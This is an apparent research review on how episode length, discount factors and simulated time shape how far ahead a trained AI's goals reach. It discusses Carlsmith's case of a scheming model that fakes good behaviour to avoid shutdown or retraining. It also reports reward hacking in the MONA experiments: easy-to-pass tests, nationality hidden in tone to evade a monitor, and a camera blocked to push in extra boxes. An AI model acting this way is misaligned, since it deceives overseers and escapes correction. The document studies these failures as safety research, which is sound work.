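# Varying episode length, discount factors and simulated time to test how far ahead a trained AI's goals reach

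## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The system acts in bounded runs called episodes, and the environment resets after each one. After many episodes the system may behave as though it had goals of its own, and those goals could reach further ahead than the episodes lasted. Some of the main arguments that AI systems could come to work against their developers concern goals that reach years ahead. Nobody can train a system on thousands of year-long episodes, so researchers have proposed varying the time span of training at small scale and checking whether the time span of the learned goals changes with it.

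In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler. Each simulated morning, the model looks through sales records and suppliers' offers, orders stock, decides which customers to protect against short deliveries, and writes notes for the next day. In each training run, the model took over the business between day 60 and day 85 of a 90-day quarter and ran it to the end, so it was in charge for a simulated month at most. The program calculated the quarter's profit only after the last day. A run earned a reward of 1 if it beat the profit that an earlier run had made starting from the same morning, and 0 otherwise.

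Suppose the model becomes a good buyer. It may have learned to care about profit only until the quarter closes, or about the profit of the business indefinitely. Good results in training fit both goals. Behavior in the last few days of the quarter also looks much the same under both, because of how Bansal and colleagues calculate the final score. Without their adjustments, a buyer with no interest in the next quarter could save money by letting customers run short. But the score writes off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it and charges the buyer for customers whose orders have shrunk, counting up to 28 days past the close. A buyer that cares only about this quarter therefore has good reason to leave the business in order for the next one.

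The results do not separate them either. On a business it had not met before, the trained model switched off its customers' protection about once a quarter, compared with nearly six times for the untrained version. Protection costs money now and saves orders weeks later. This apparent patience need not come from long-range goals, since the instructions to both versions recommended protection and a buyer that cared about nothing after day 90 would also keep it on. Bansal and colleagues aimed for competence with delayed effects, which is different from how far ahead a system's concern extends.

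### How training shapes a goal

A simple maze experiment illustrates the basic vocabulary. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) places an agent in a small grid with walls and one goal object, such as a red cross. At each step the agent sees a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a move, and here the policy is a neural network. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other move gives a reward of -0.1. The episode also ends after 200 moves if the agent has not reached the object. A learning algorithm then uses the rewards to compute a training update, a small change to the network's numerical weights that makes moves that led to high reward more likely.

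The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At 1, a late reward counts in full. At lower values, later rewards count for less, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. For language models that learn from tasks with checkable answers, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual setup as a single reward at the end of the episode and a discount factor of 1, so delay within the episode does not reduce the reward's weight.

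Training uses reward to compute updates to the network's weights, and the system need not know about the reward or want it. The updates strengthen whatever inside the network produced the rewarded behaviour, and more than one internal mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Saying that such a system "wants" or "cares about" something is shorthand for a pattern in its choices. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use "goal" in a similar way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In their usage, a system has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not the network contains anything like a representation of that task.

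Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns the wrong pattern from a correct training reward, so that in a new situation it competently pursues something its designers did not intend. (When the reward itself is a poor stand-in for what the designers want, the usual term is goal misspecification; see the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.) Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and rewarded them for reaching it. When they then put the coin somewhere else, the agents dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before, but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels reduced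 the problem considerably.

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that varied episode length. Their agent is rewarded for collecting apples in a grid where monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which bring no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step ones kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the later period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Longer episodes did change the learned goal, but Shah and colleagues attribute the change to the agents seeing more kinds of situation. This could happen without the agents looking further ahead, so any experiment that lengthens episodes to study time horizons has to account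 for this explanation.

Learned goals can also be fairly consistent and fairly durable. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, some on one goal object and some on two in succession, then tested them with pairs of objects in mazes unlike the training mazes. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, a simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which object it would reach more often, though training had not required consistent preferences. Features that mattered in the first stage of training still had some influence after the second. If time spans behave as shapes and colours did, a system's horizon could depend on its early training as well as on the latest round. This is a guess by analogy, since the agents never had to choose between sooner and later outcomes.

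In the shopkeeper's case, profit this quarter and profit over the indefinite future coincide during training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did, and it is unclear which one the system has learned to pursue.

### Why the horizon matters

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the fullest account of why it matters how far ahead an AI's goals reach. He considers a model with situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is an AI in training and roughly how the training works. Its developers wanted a helpful scientific assistant, but it has learned a goal closer to following its own curiosity, even when that means being harmful or dishonest. They test it by giving it a chance to misbehave.

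If the model's goal covers only the current episode, Carlsmith argues, it will take the opening. It may know that a bad score will follow and that the next update will alter its successors' goals, but those events lie outside anything it cares about. The developers see the fault and can work on it. Now let the goal be to follow its curiosity over all time. Exposure then has a price, because developers who discover the fault may shut the model down or retrain it, and much more curiosity lies in the future than in this one test. Behaving well for the moment, and waiting for a time when nobody can interfere, may be the better plan. Carlsmith calls a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later a schemer, and a concern for what happens after the episode is one of his three requirements for scheming. (He counts as the episode the stretch of time over which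 training really does press a model to care about consequences, which can differ from the unit that designers call by that name.)

The argument is a reason to watch a model's horizon, but the horizon alone does not settle how the model will behave. Carlsmith doubts that hiding is always the obvious strategy for a model with long-range goals, since its goals may change despite its caution, or the chance it is waiting for may never come. A short horizon also becomes less reassuring as episodes get longer. If episodes lasted a month, a model that wanted only a high score on the current episode would still have a motive to join an attempt to seize control of the scoring, provided the attempt raised its score within the month.

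Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, links the worry to commercial incentives. Companies can make money from systems that pursue results in the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive. Training on such tasks rewards acquiring resources and influence, which help with almost any long-term aim. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, and that most such agents would have reason to fake good behaviour to keep their goals intact until deployment. At the beginning of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25%, the highest of the three routes he listed, though this is a personal judgement that nobody can yet check. In late 2025 he still considered this route the most concerning, and thought developers had hardly encountered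 it because they did so little training of this kind.

As an example of where things were heading, he gave the simulated vending-machine business that Backlund and Petersson (2025) built as a test in *Vending-Bench*. He wrote that training on a task like that would select for self-preservation and power-seeking. A year later, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on a similar task, but for only four updates, so their work provides little evidence about what heavy training would do.

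### The cost of a real year

The direct way to find out would be to train models on long real tasks and examine their goals afterwards. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year. The company could let the model act for a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat. He rejects this plan because there isn't enough time. Bansal and colleagues used 16 runs for each of their four updates. If each run took a real year, the four updates would take four years even with all 16 businesses running in parallel, because each update needs the results of the runs before it. Four updates is also very few. Brown and Young's maze agents made three million moves in each stage of training, which is at least 15,000 episodes of up to 200 moves each.

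A company could instead use short episodes and reward the model according to whether an assessor thinks its conduct will lead to long-run profit. Carlsmith describes this as deliberately trying to cause goal misgeneralization, because the reward depends on nothing that happens after the episode, yet the company hopes the model will come to care about later results. The model might instead learn to please the assessor. The 28-day charge for lost customers in the simulated wholesaler is a milder version of this method, with a formula in place of the assessor.

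Simulated time is another way to study long horizons without waiting for them to pass. In Vending-Bench, each tool use moves the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the model can skip to the next morning when it likes. Backlund and Petersson report that most runs took five to ten real hours, and that the longest-lasting model reached day 222. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor that covers a full simulated year, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, have models run a software start-up for 500 simulated days. These benchmarks show that a long period of simulated business can fit into a working day, but they test ability, not what goals a model would develop if it were trained over such a period.

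### Small experiments in place of the real case

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately building small AI models with a suspected flaw and studying it where it can do no harm, much as biologists study mice or fruit flies when they cannot experiment on people. They rank these demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, the model shows the bad behaviour because researchers trained or prompted it to. In more realistic ones, the behaviour appears under special conditions that favour it, then under ordinary training, and finally despite training meant to prevent it. The least realistic demonstrations prove only that the behaviour is possible, while those near the top of the ranking give evidence about how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested charting how the likelihood of a flaw changes as researchers vary individual features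 of training, such as how often it rewarded the wrong behaviour. In 2025 Hubinger named long-horizon reinforcement learning as the next big thing he wanted to study with model organisms.

Carlsmith had already sketched an experiment of this kind for time horizons. He suggested training models on episodes of different lengths and then testing how far ahead their concern extends, for example by offering them a choice between a few gold coins now and more coins later. He would begin with models that lack situational awareness, since a model that does not know it is in training has no reason to disguise its preferences. The models would still need some sense of time and the ability to weigh a sacrifice now against a gain later, which the agents in the early maze and coin experiments may have lacked.

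Researchers can vary three features of training in such an experiment. They can change the episode length, so that the environment resets after ten steps or after a thousand. They can change the discount factor, so that late rewards count for more or less, while keeping the episode length fixed. They can also change how much simulated time passes between decisions, so that the same number of decisions covers a day in one version of the shop and a year in another.

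Varying episode length, discount factors or simulated time changes the training horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count, or appear to count, in training. The goal horizon is how far ahead the trained system itself cares about consequences, as shown by the trade-offs it makes. The main question is whether the goal horizon matches the training horizon, so that a model trained on months cares about months, or whether a goal, once learned, extends past any limit set in training. Compressing time raises a second question, which is whether the model learns to look ahead by simulated time or by number of messages. The longest Vending-Bench run fitted 222 simulated days into at most 2,000 messages, or about nine per day. A model trained at that pace might learn to plan months ahead, or only a certain number of messages ahead, and the two might no longer cover the same period in a shop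 that runs in real time.

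## Which consequences training actually rewards

Researchers can't say that a model's goal reaches past its training horizon until they know where that horizon ends. A natural place to put it is the end of an episode, a term that Carlsmith points out has two meanings. An intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designers decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. An incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training pushes the model to care about consequences, because those consequences can causally affect the updates to its weights.

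The length of the whole training run puts an upper limit on the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, a run lasts from January 1 to July 1, so no update can depend on anything that an action causes more than six months later. The incentivized episode may be much shorter, and its length is not always obvious. Suppose the designers call each day an episode, and each day an agent chooses between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, then consequences a day later affect what it learns, so the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

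After talking to several reinforcement learning researchers, Carlsmith concluded that at least some training algorithms won't necessarily teach the agent to give, even though agents that give collect more points in the long run. He called his own understanding hazy, but experiments on very simple learners support him. They also show that small changes to the training method can reverse the result.

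### Episodes that are longer than they look

The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode already differ in the training of language models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models on short games such as rock-paper-scissors and Minesweeper. They call each game an episode, and the environment resets after it, so the intuitive episode is one game. But the model plays three games in a row under the same hidden conditions, can still see the record of the earlier games, and is rewarded for the number of games it wins. The learning algorithm compares these totals across several attempts and reinforces everything the model wrote in the better ones, so the incentivized episode is all three games. A model that loses the first match of rock-paper-scissors while working out its opponent's habits can therefore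 still do better than in its other attempts by winning the next two.

*LatentGym* (2026) compares two versions of the model Qwen3-8B, one trained on single tasks and the other on sequences of tasks that share a hidden feature, with reward for the whole sequence. The version trained on sequences scored 55% higher on average on the last task. This shows that it had learned to use evidence from earlier tasks, but not whether it would accept a loss on one task to do better on a later one.

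The same problem can arise within a single sentence. A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Carlsmith notes that in a transformer, the usual design for language models, this training also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones. Anyone who treated each prediction as the incentivized episode would wrongly conclude that training had not encouraged the model to prepare for later tokens.

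### An objection to the definition

A commenter under Carlsmith's post argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith describes it as a unit of time beyond which, by definition, training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The commenter replies that a definition can settle only which events cause the updates, not which concerns the updates encourage, and these concerns may extend further into the future than the events do.

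The commenter imagines developers who have excellent tools for reading a network's internals. They pick a date and reward every sign that the model cares about what happens after it. Everything that causes the updates happens before that date, but the developers are clearly training the model to care about what comes later. The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode" instead, and says the important factor is how reliably good performance within the episode goes together with a goal beyond it.

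Nobody has replied to this comment, but Carlsmith concedes part of the point in his own text. He grants that a long-range goal might earn more reward than a short-range one, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the network free for the task. He says it would then be natural to describe training as directly pressing the model towards the long-range goal. He would still call the goal beyond-episode, because the updates do not causally depend on anything that happens so late. He admits that a precise definition is tricky and encourages others to attempt one.

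The objection weakens one of Carlsmith's arguments. His most basic reason for not expecting beyond-episode goals is that training applies no direct pressure towards them, and this is less reassuring if indirect pressure is common. The objection matters much less for using the concept in experiments. Researchers can check from the training setup whether a later event can affect an update. They need to know this before they can investigate whether the updates encourage goals that reach even further.

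### A learner that plays against its past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a version of the daily dilemma on learners simple enough to analyse by hand. They studied systems that raise their scores by changing the situations they will face later. For example, a news recommender built to predict clicks could do better by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner tends to act on it.

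Their test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent's opponent is itself, one step earlier. It cannot see its previous move, but its reward depends on that move as well as on the present one:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

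In either row, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2. In either column, having cooperated on the previous step raises the reward by 1. With discount factor γ, one act of cooperation changes the agent's discounted reward by −1/2 + γ, so cooperating increases it only when γ is greater than 1/2. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the learner myopic and lead it to defect.

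They first used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows it. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. With plain REINFORCE, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

On average, training pushes the agent towards defection whatever its previous move was. If q is the agent's current probability of defecting, the average push is proportional to q(1 − q) times the difference between the reward for defecting and the reward for cooperating. That difference is always 1/2, because the extra point for past cooperation appears in both rewards and cancels out. This also answers Carlsmith's doubt about the daily dilemma, which is whether an unexpectedly good day might reinforce the generosity that led to it. A good day reinforces whatever the agent does on that day, whether giving or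 taking, and over many days these effects cancel.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps (the interval), it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This selection process is an outer loop around ordinary learning.

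Many of the agents now learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same and γ was still 0. Cooperation was more common with short intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to select. Krueger and colleagues also tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more cooperation in the larger ones, which were more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperated and did well.

A prediction task gave similar results. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each averaging 0, so the most accurate guess for both was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent made the most accurate guesses. Learners trained with population-based training and a large population often made the less accurate guess for the second number, which let them predict the first number on the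 next step.

Carlsmith describes a simpler outer loop, in which a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft and the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. This selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games when doing so improves their last one. He adds that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the updates. But a researcher might introduce one without noticing, for example by training on ten-step episodes, saving several versions of the model, and keeping the one that performs best over a thousand steps. This selection rewards consequences beyond the tenth step, which the updates could not.

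### Why the myopic learners cooperated

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the updates do. An agent that cooperates throughout the interval earns 0 on the last step, while one that defects throughout earns −1/2, so population-based training copies the cooperator. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

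Population-based training, however, produced some cooperation even with an interval of one step, when its horizon was no longer than that of the updates. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between an agent's present move and its previous one. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it is probably collecting the extra point.

They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so population-based training replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the last move in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector now earns −1/2. If both keep defecting, by the table they each earn −1/2 on the step after that, while the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then favours the cooperators, even though it depends only on reward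 at the current step.

Krueger and colleagues showed that correlation can produce cooperation even without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. With γ at 0, the estimate is the average reward the action has earned so far. Their agent chose the action with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it chose at random. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But in three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

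The agent tends to repeat its last move. When it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, so it earns 0. Many defections follow another defection and earn −1/2. Occasionally the agent defects after cooperating and earns 1/2, and a few of these rewards can raise the average for defecting above the average for cooperating. The agent then defects several times in a row, losing 1/2 each time after the first, and returns to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. Under the reward table, this implies that the agent cooperates about 86% of the time, which fits the observed range.

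Overall, 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, a smaller share than in the first five. Krueger and colleagues had given each agent an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and had set the previous move to cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. Where cooperation did take hold, it persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

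*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) contains a theoretical result relevant to these unstable averages. It proves that when rewards can depend on the agent's policy itself as well as on its actions, an algorithm that learns the values of actions, as Q-learning does, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its every action is the best available to an agent that follows that policy. Always cooperating in the dilemma would fail this test, because the agent could earn 1/2 instead of 0 by defecting once. The comparison is loose, since the dilemma's rewards depend on the previous move and not directly on the policy, but it fits the behaviour of the Q-learners, which kept moving between cooperation and defection. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026)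 cites the proof as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. Since cooperating no longer helps a learner outperform its rivals, the outer loop no longer favours cooperation.

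In the dilemma and the prediction task, context swapping reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. It worked less well with a population of 10 and an interval of one step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the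 service drifted apart, so what worked in one no longer worked in another.

The dilemma's simplicity makes it useful for studying horizons. An agent whose whole policy is one number cannot represent a goal about the future, so its cooperation must come from the training process. The experiment therefore isolates the training horizon from any learned goal. It also shows that setting γ to 0 and calling each step an episode does not guarantee a training horizon of one step.

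### Rewarding a forecast

In the cases just discussed, the later consequences happened and then affected training. The company in the earlier example instead relies on a forecast, rewarding conduct that seems likely to bring long-run profit. Carlsmith compares two cases. In one, a model acts, collects some gold coins a little later, and is then updated based on how many it collected. In the other, a human predicts the number of coins immediately after the action, and the model is updated based on that prediction before any coins appear. If the prediction is perfect, the two updates are identical.

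Carlsmith nevertheless counts only consequences that have happened. If the company's model comes to care about long-run profit, he classes this as a beyond-episode goal, even though the company wanted it and the training may have worked as planned. The category therefore includes both goals that developers intended and goals that arise by accident.

The distinction matters for experiments because forecasts can cover any period. Carlsmith notes that episode length does not limit how far ahead a supervisor can look, and so does not limit how far ahead the model learns to think. He also expects forecasts to be less precise than results. A supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A reward based on what had happened after three years could distinguish success with such harm from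 success without it. With forecasts alone, the supervisor has less control over which long-range goal the model learns.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use forecasts as a safety measure in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially when the hack takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for making a later hack possible. Under MONA, each update depends only on the reward for the current step. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but the overseer must not base this judgement on what the step actually leads to.

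Two of the three tests of MONA used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and the code's reward depended on passing those tests. A separate model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code, even though both versions received the same scores for each step.

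In the other language task, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

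Ordinary reinforcement learning took the model above that limit without triggering the monitor. The model had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more doubtful tone, and to use that tone in its decisions. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its score.

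The third test, Camera Dropbox, is the most relevant to time horizons because Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the training method adds up rewards (the optimization horizon) from 1 to the full 50. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points on each step when it doesn't. The designers want it to push in just one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The agent received approval based on how well an ideal, honest agent would do from each position, sometimes with random errors added.

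With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. When the approval contained large errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. In another version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, and the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

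This is close to a dose-response study, but it does not show how a learned goal responds to the training horizon, because Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which directly calculates the best plan for a given number of steps. The agent looks ahead exactly as far as the calculation does, so there is no learned goal that could reach further. They also trained small neural networks, which could in principle have learned such a goal, but with these they compared only MONA and ordinary training. In two of the three ordinary runs, the network learned to block the camera, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. MONA also removed the hack from a network that started out using it every time.

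In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) uses data released by Farquhar and colleagues to report that the neural network with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and the MONA network never did. Heath also ran small experiments with horizons of one and four steps, replacing the ideal approval with approval from a simple trained model. None of these runs learned to hack much. But they trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and the best of them did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that seldom succeeds at anything has few opportunities to hack, so these runs provide little evidence about the effect of the horizon. Heath lists a systematic study of longer horizons as future work.

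Farquhar and colleagues also found that the source of the approval can undo the effect of a short horizon. In the loan task, they based approval for a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. Each update to the summary writer still covered only one step, but the model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. The fixed copy responded to that tone, so the reward for the summary depended on its effect on the later decision. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from using an overseer's prediction to playing out the whole episode and using the actual result. The latter is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

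The MONA paper says that its method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none will occur. A model might bring such habits from elsewhere in its training, or stumble on a hack whose early steps happen to be rewarded immediately. A longer horizon also does not always lead to a higher total reward. In the paper's three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A researcher who saw only these totals could easily misjudge which agent had the longer horizon.

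### Measuring the training horizon first

To claim that a goal extends beyond the training horizon, researchers therefore also need to measure that horizon. Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely, and thinks experiments are important too. The examination has to cover the episode length and the discount factor, which are separate controls. It also has to establish what survives a reset, such as a record of earlier games, whether anyone selects among models by their performance over a longer period, and whether the evaluators see later results before they assign a reward.

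Researchers could check the answer by adapting the dilemma designed by Krueger and colleagues. In their own training setup, they would offer a similar choice, with a small loss now and a larger gain after a chosen delay. They would keep the same algorithm, resets and selection rules, but use a learner too simple to have goals of its own. The longest delay at which training still teaches the learner to accept the loss would be an estimate of the training horizon. Q-learning cooperated in only a third of runs, and only from a special start, so they would need to repeat the test many times from different starting points.

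When a reward includes a forecast, researchers should report both the last day whose events can affect training and the last day the forecast covers. In the produce business from the previous section, no event after day 90 can affect an update, but the final score includes a charge for orders predicted to be lost over the next 28 days. A buyer that looks after its customers for the sake of day 110 has a beyond-episode goal by Carlsmith's definition, even though the score rewards that concern. Only a concern that extends past day 118 would go beyond both limits.

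## Episode length and discount factor as two separate controls

Episode length and the discount factor both limit how far ahead consequences count in training. The end of an episode excludes all later consequences from the score, whereas discounting shrinks a reward with each step of delay but never to zero. Researchers can change one while holding the other fixed, although with many common settings one of them has almost no effect.

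### From discount factor to horizon

With discounting, an algorithm trains the agent to maximize the discounted return. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ one step later, r₂ two steps later and so on, this is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. In a task that never ends, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Another common measure is the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight. It equals ln(0.5)/ln(γ), which is about 69 steps when γ is 0.99 and 693 when γ is 0.999.

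The half-life is easier to relate to behaviour than the effective horizon is. An agent that discounts at 0.99 should wait 60 steps to get 2 points instead of 1 now, but should not wait 80. The effective horizon can mislead because it sounds like a boundary, when a reward one effective horizon away still has about 37% of its full weight.

The same increase in γ lengthens the effective horizon more when γ is closer to 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 lengthens it from 10 steps to about 11, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it from 50 to 100. Researchers running a dose-response study should therefore choose values of γ by the horizons they produce.

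Engineers also set γ for reasons unrelated to how far ahead an agent should look. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle through re-entry. They note that a γ below 1 reduces the variance of the return, which is how much the discounted total reward varies by chance between runs. A researcher who raises γ to lengthen the horizon may therefore also make learning noisier, and an agent that has learned badly can look like one that does not care about the future.

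### Which control sets the horizon

When N steps of an episode remain, the weights add up to (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). This sum shows how much each control matters:

| Episode length | γ | Weight of the last reward, seen from the first step | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 0.999 | 0.91 | 95 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 0.37 | 632 |

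In a 100-step episode with γ at 0.999, the last step still has about nine-tenths of its full weight, so the end of the episode sets the horizon. Raising γ to 1 would increase the sum of the weights over all steps only from 95 to 100, while making the episode ten times longer with γ still at 0.999 would increase it to 632.

In a 1,000-step episode with γ at 0.9, the discount factor sets the horizon. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, so it would have to be almost 38,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count for as much. Lengthening the episode doesn't extend this horizon. If researchers found the same goal in agents trained on 100-step and 1,000-step episodes at this γ, they would learn nothing about whether goals follow the training horizon, because both agents were trained with the same one.

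The horizon set by the discount factor stays the same throughout an episode, while the horizon set by the episode's end shrinks with every step. At step 90 of a 100-step episode, the agent has only ten steps left to affect, whatever γ is. Over the whole episode it has about 50 steps left on average, and it has a 100-step training horizon only at its first decision.

### What the algorithm does at the cut-off

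Two training runs with the same episode length and the same γ can still have different training horizons if their algorithms handle reaching the time limit differently.

Along with the policy, many algorithms learn a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come from a given situation. To judge a move, the algorithm adds the reward the agent has just received to γ times the value estimate for the next situation, a method called bootstrapping. At a time limit, the algorithm can add nothing to the reward, which treats the cut-off as the true end of the task, or it can add the discounted value estimate as usual, which trains the agent as though the task continued.

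In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that how to treat a time limit depends on its purpose. A football match ends after 90 minutes, but a robot that should walk indefinitely may train in short episodes only because frequent resets give it more varied experience. For the robot, they recommend bootstrapping at the cut-off, using the agent's estimate of later rewards. The agent can estimate rewards beyond the cut-off because it may have met similar situations early in other episodes and seen what followed. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise starting episodes from many different situations.

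"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" shows how the treatment of a time limit changes what an agent learns, using a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1 point, staying still costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a reward. Three Q-learning agents, all with a γ of 0.99, learned different policies. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearer reward if it had enough steps and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always headed for the reward of 50, as if the three-step limit did not exist. An ordinary agent, which could not see the remaining time and did not bootstrap at the limit, always headed for the nearer reward, even when it had too few steps to get there.

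In a larger test, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using episodes of only 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours.

How long a behaviour lasts is a poor guide to how far ahead the agent looks. This robot's behaviour outlasts its training episodes by a factor of 5,000, but that does not show that its goals extend to events two hours ahead. With a γ of 0.99, which Pardo and colleagues used in their comparisons on this robot, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A robot that at every moment avoids falling over in the next 100 steps will also stay upright for a million.

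Bootstrapping at the cut-off works like the forecasts in the previous section, so researchers who use it should likewise report separately how far ahead the value estimate reaches and how long the episode lasts.

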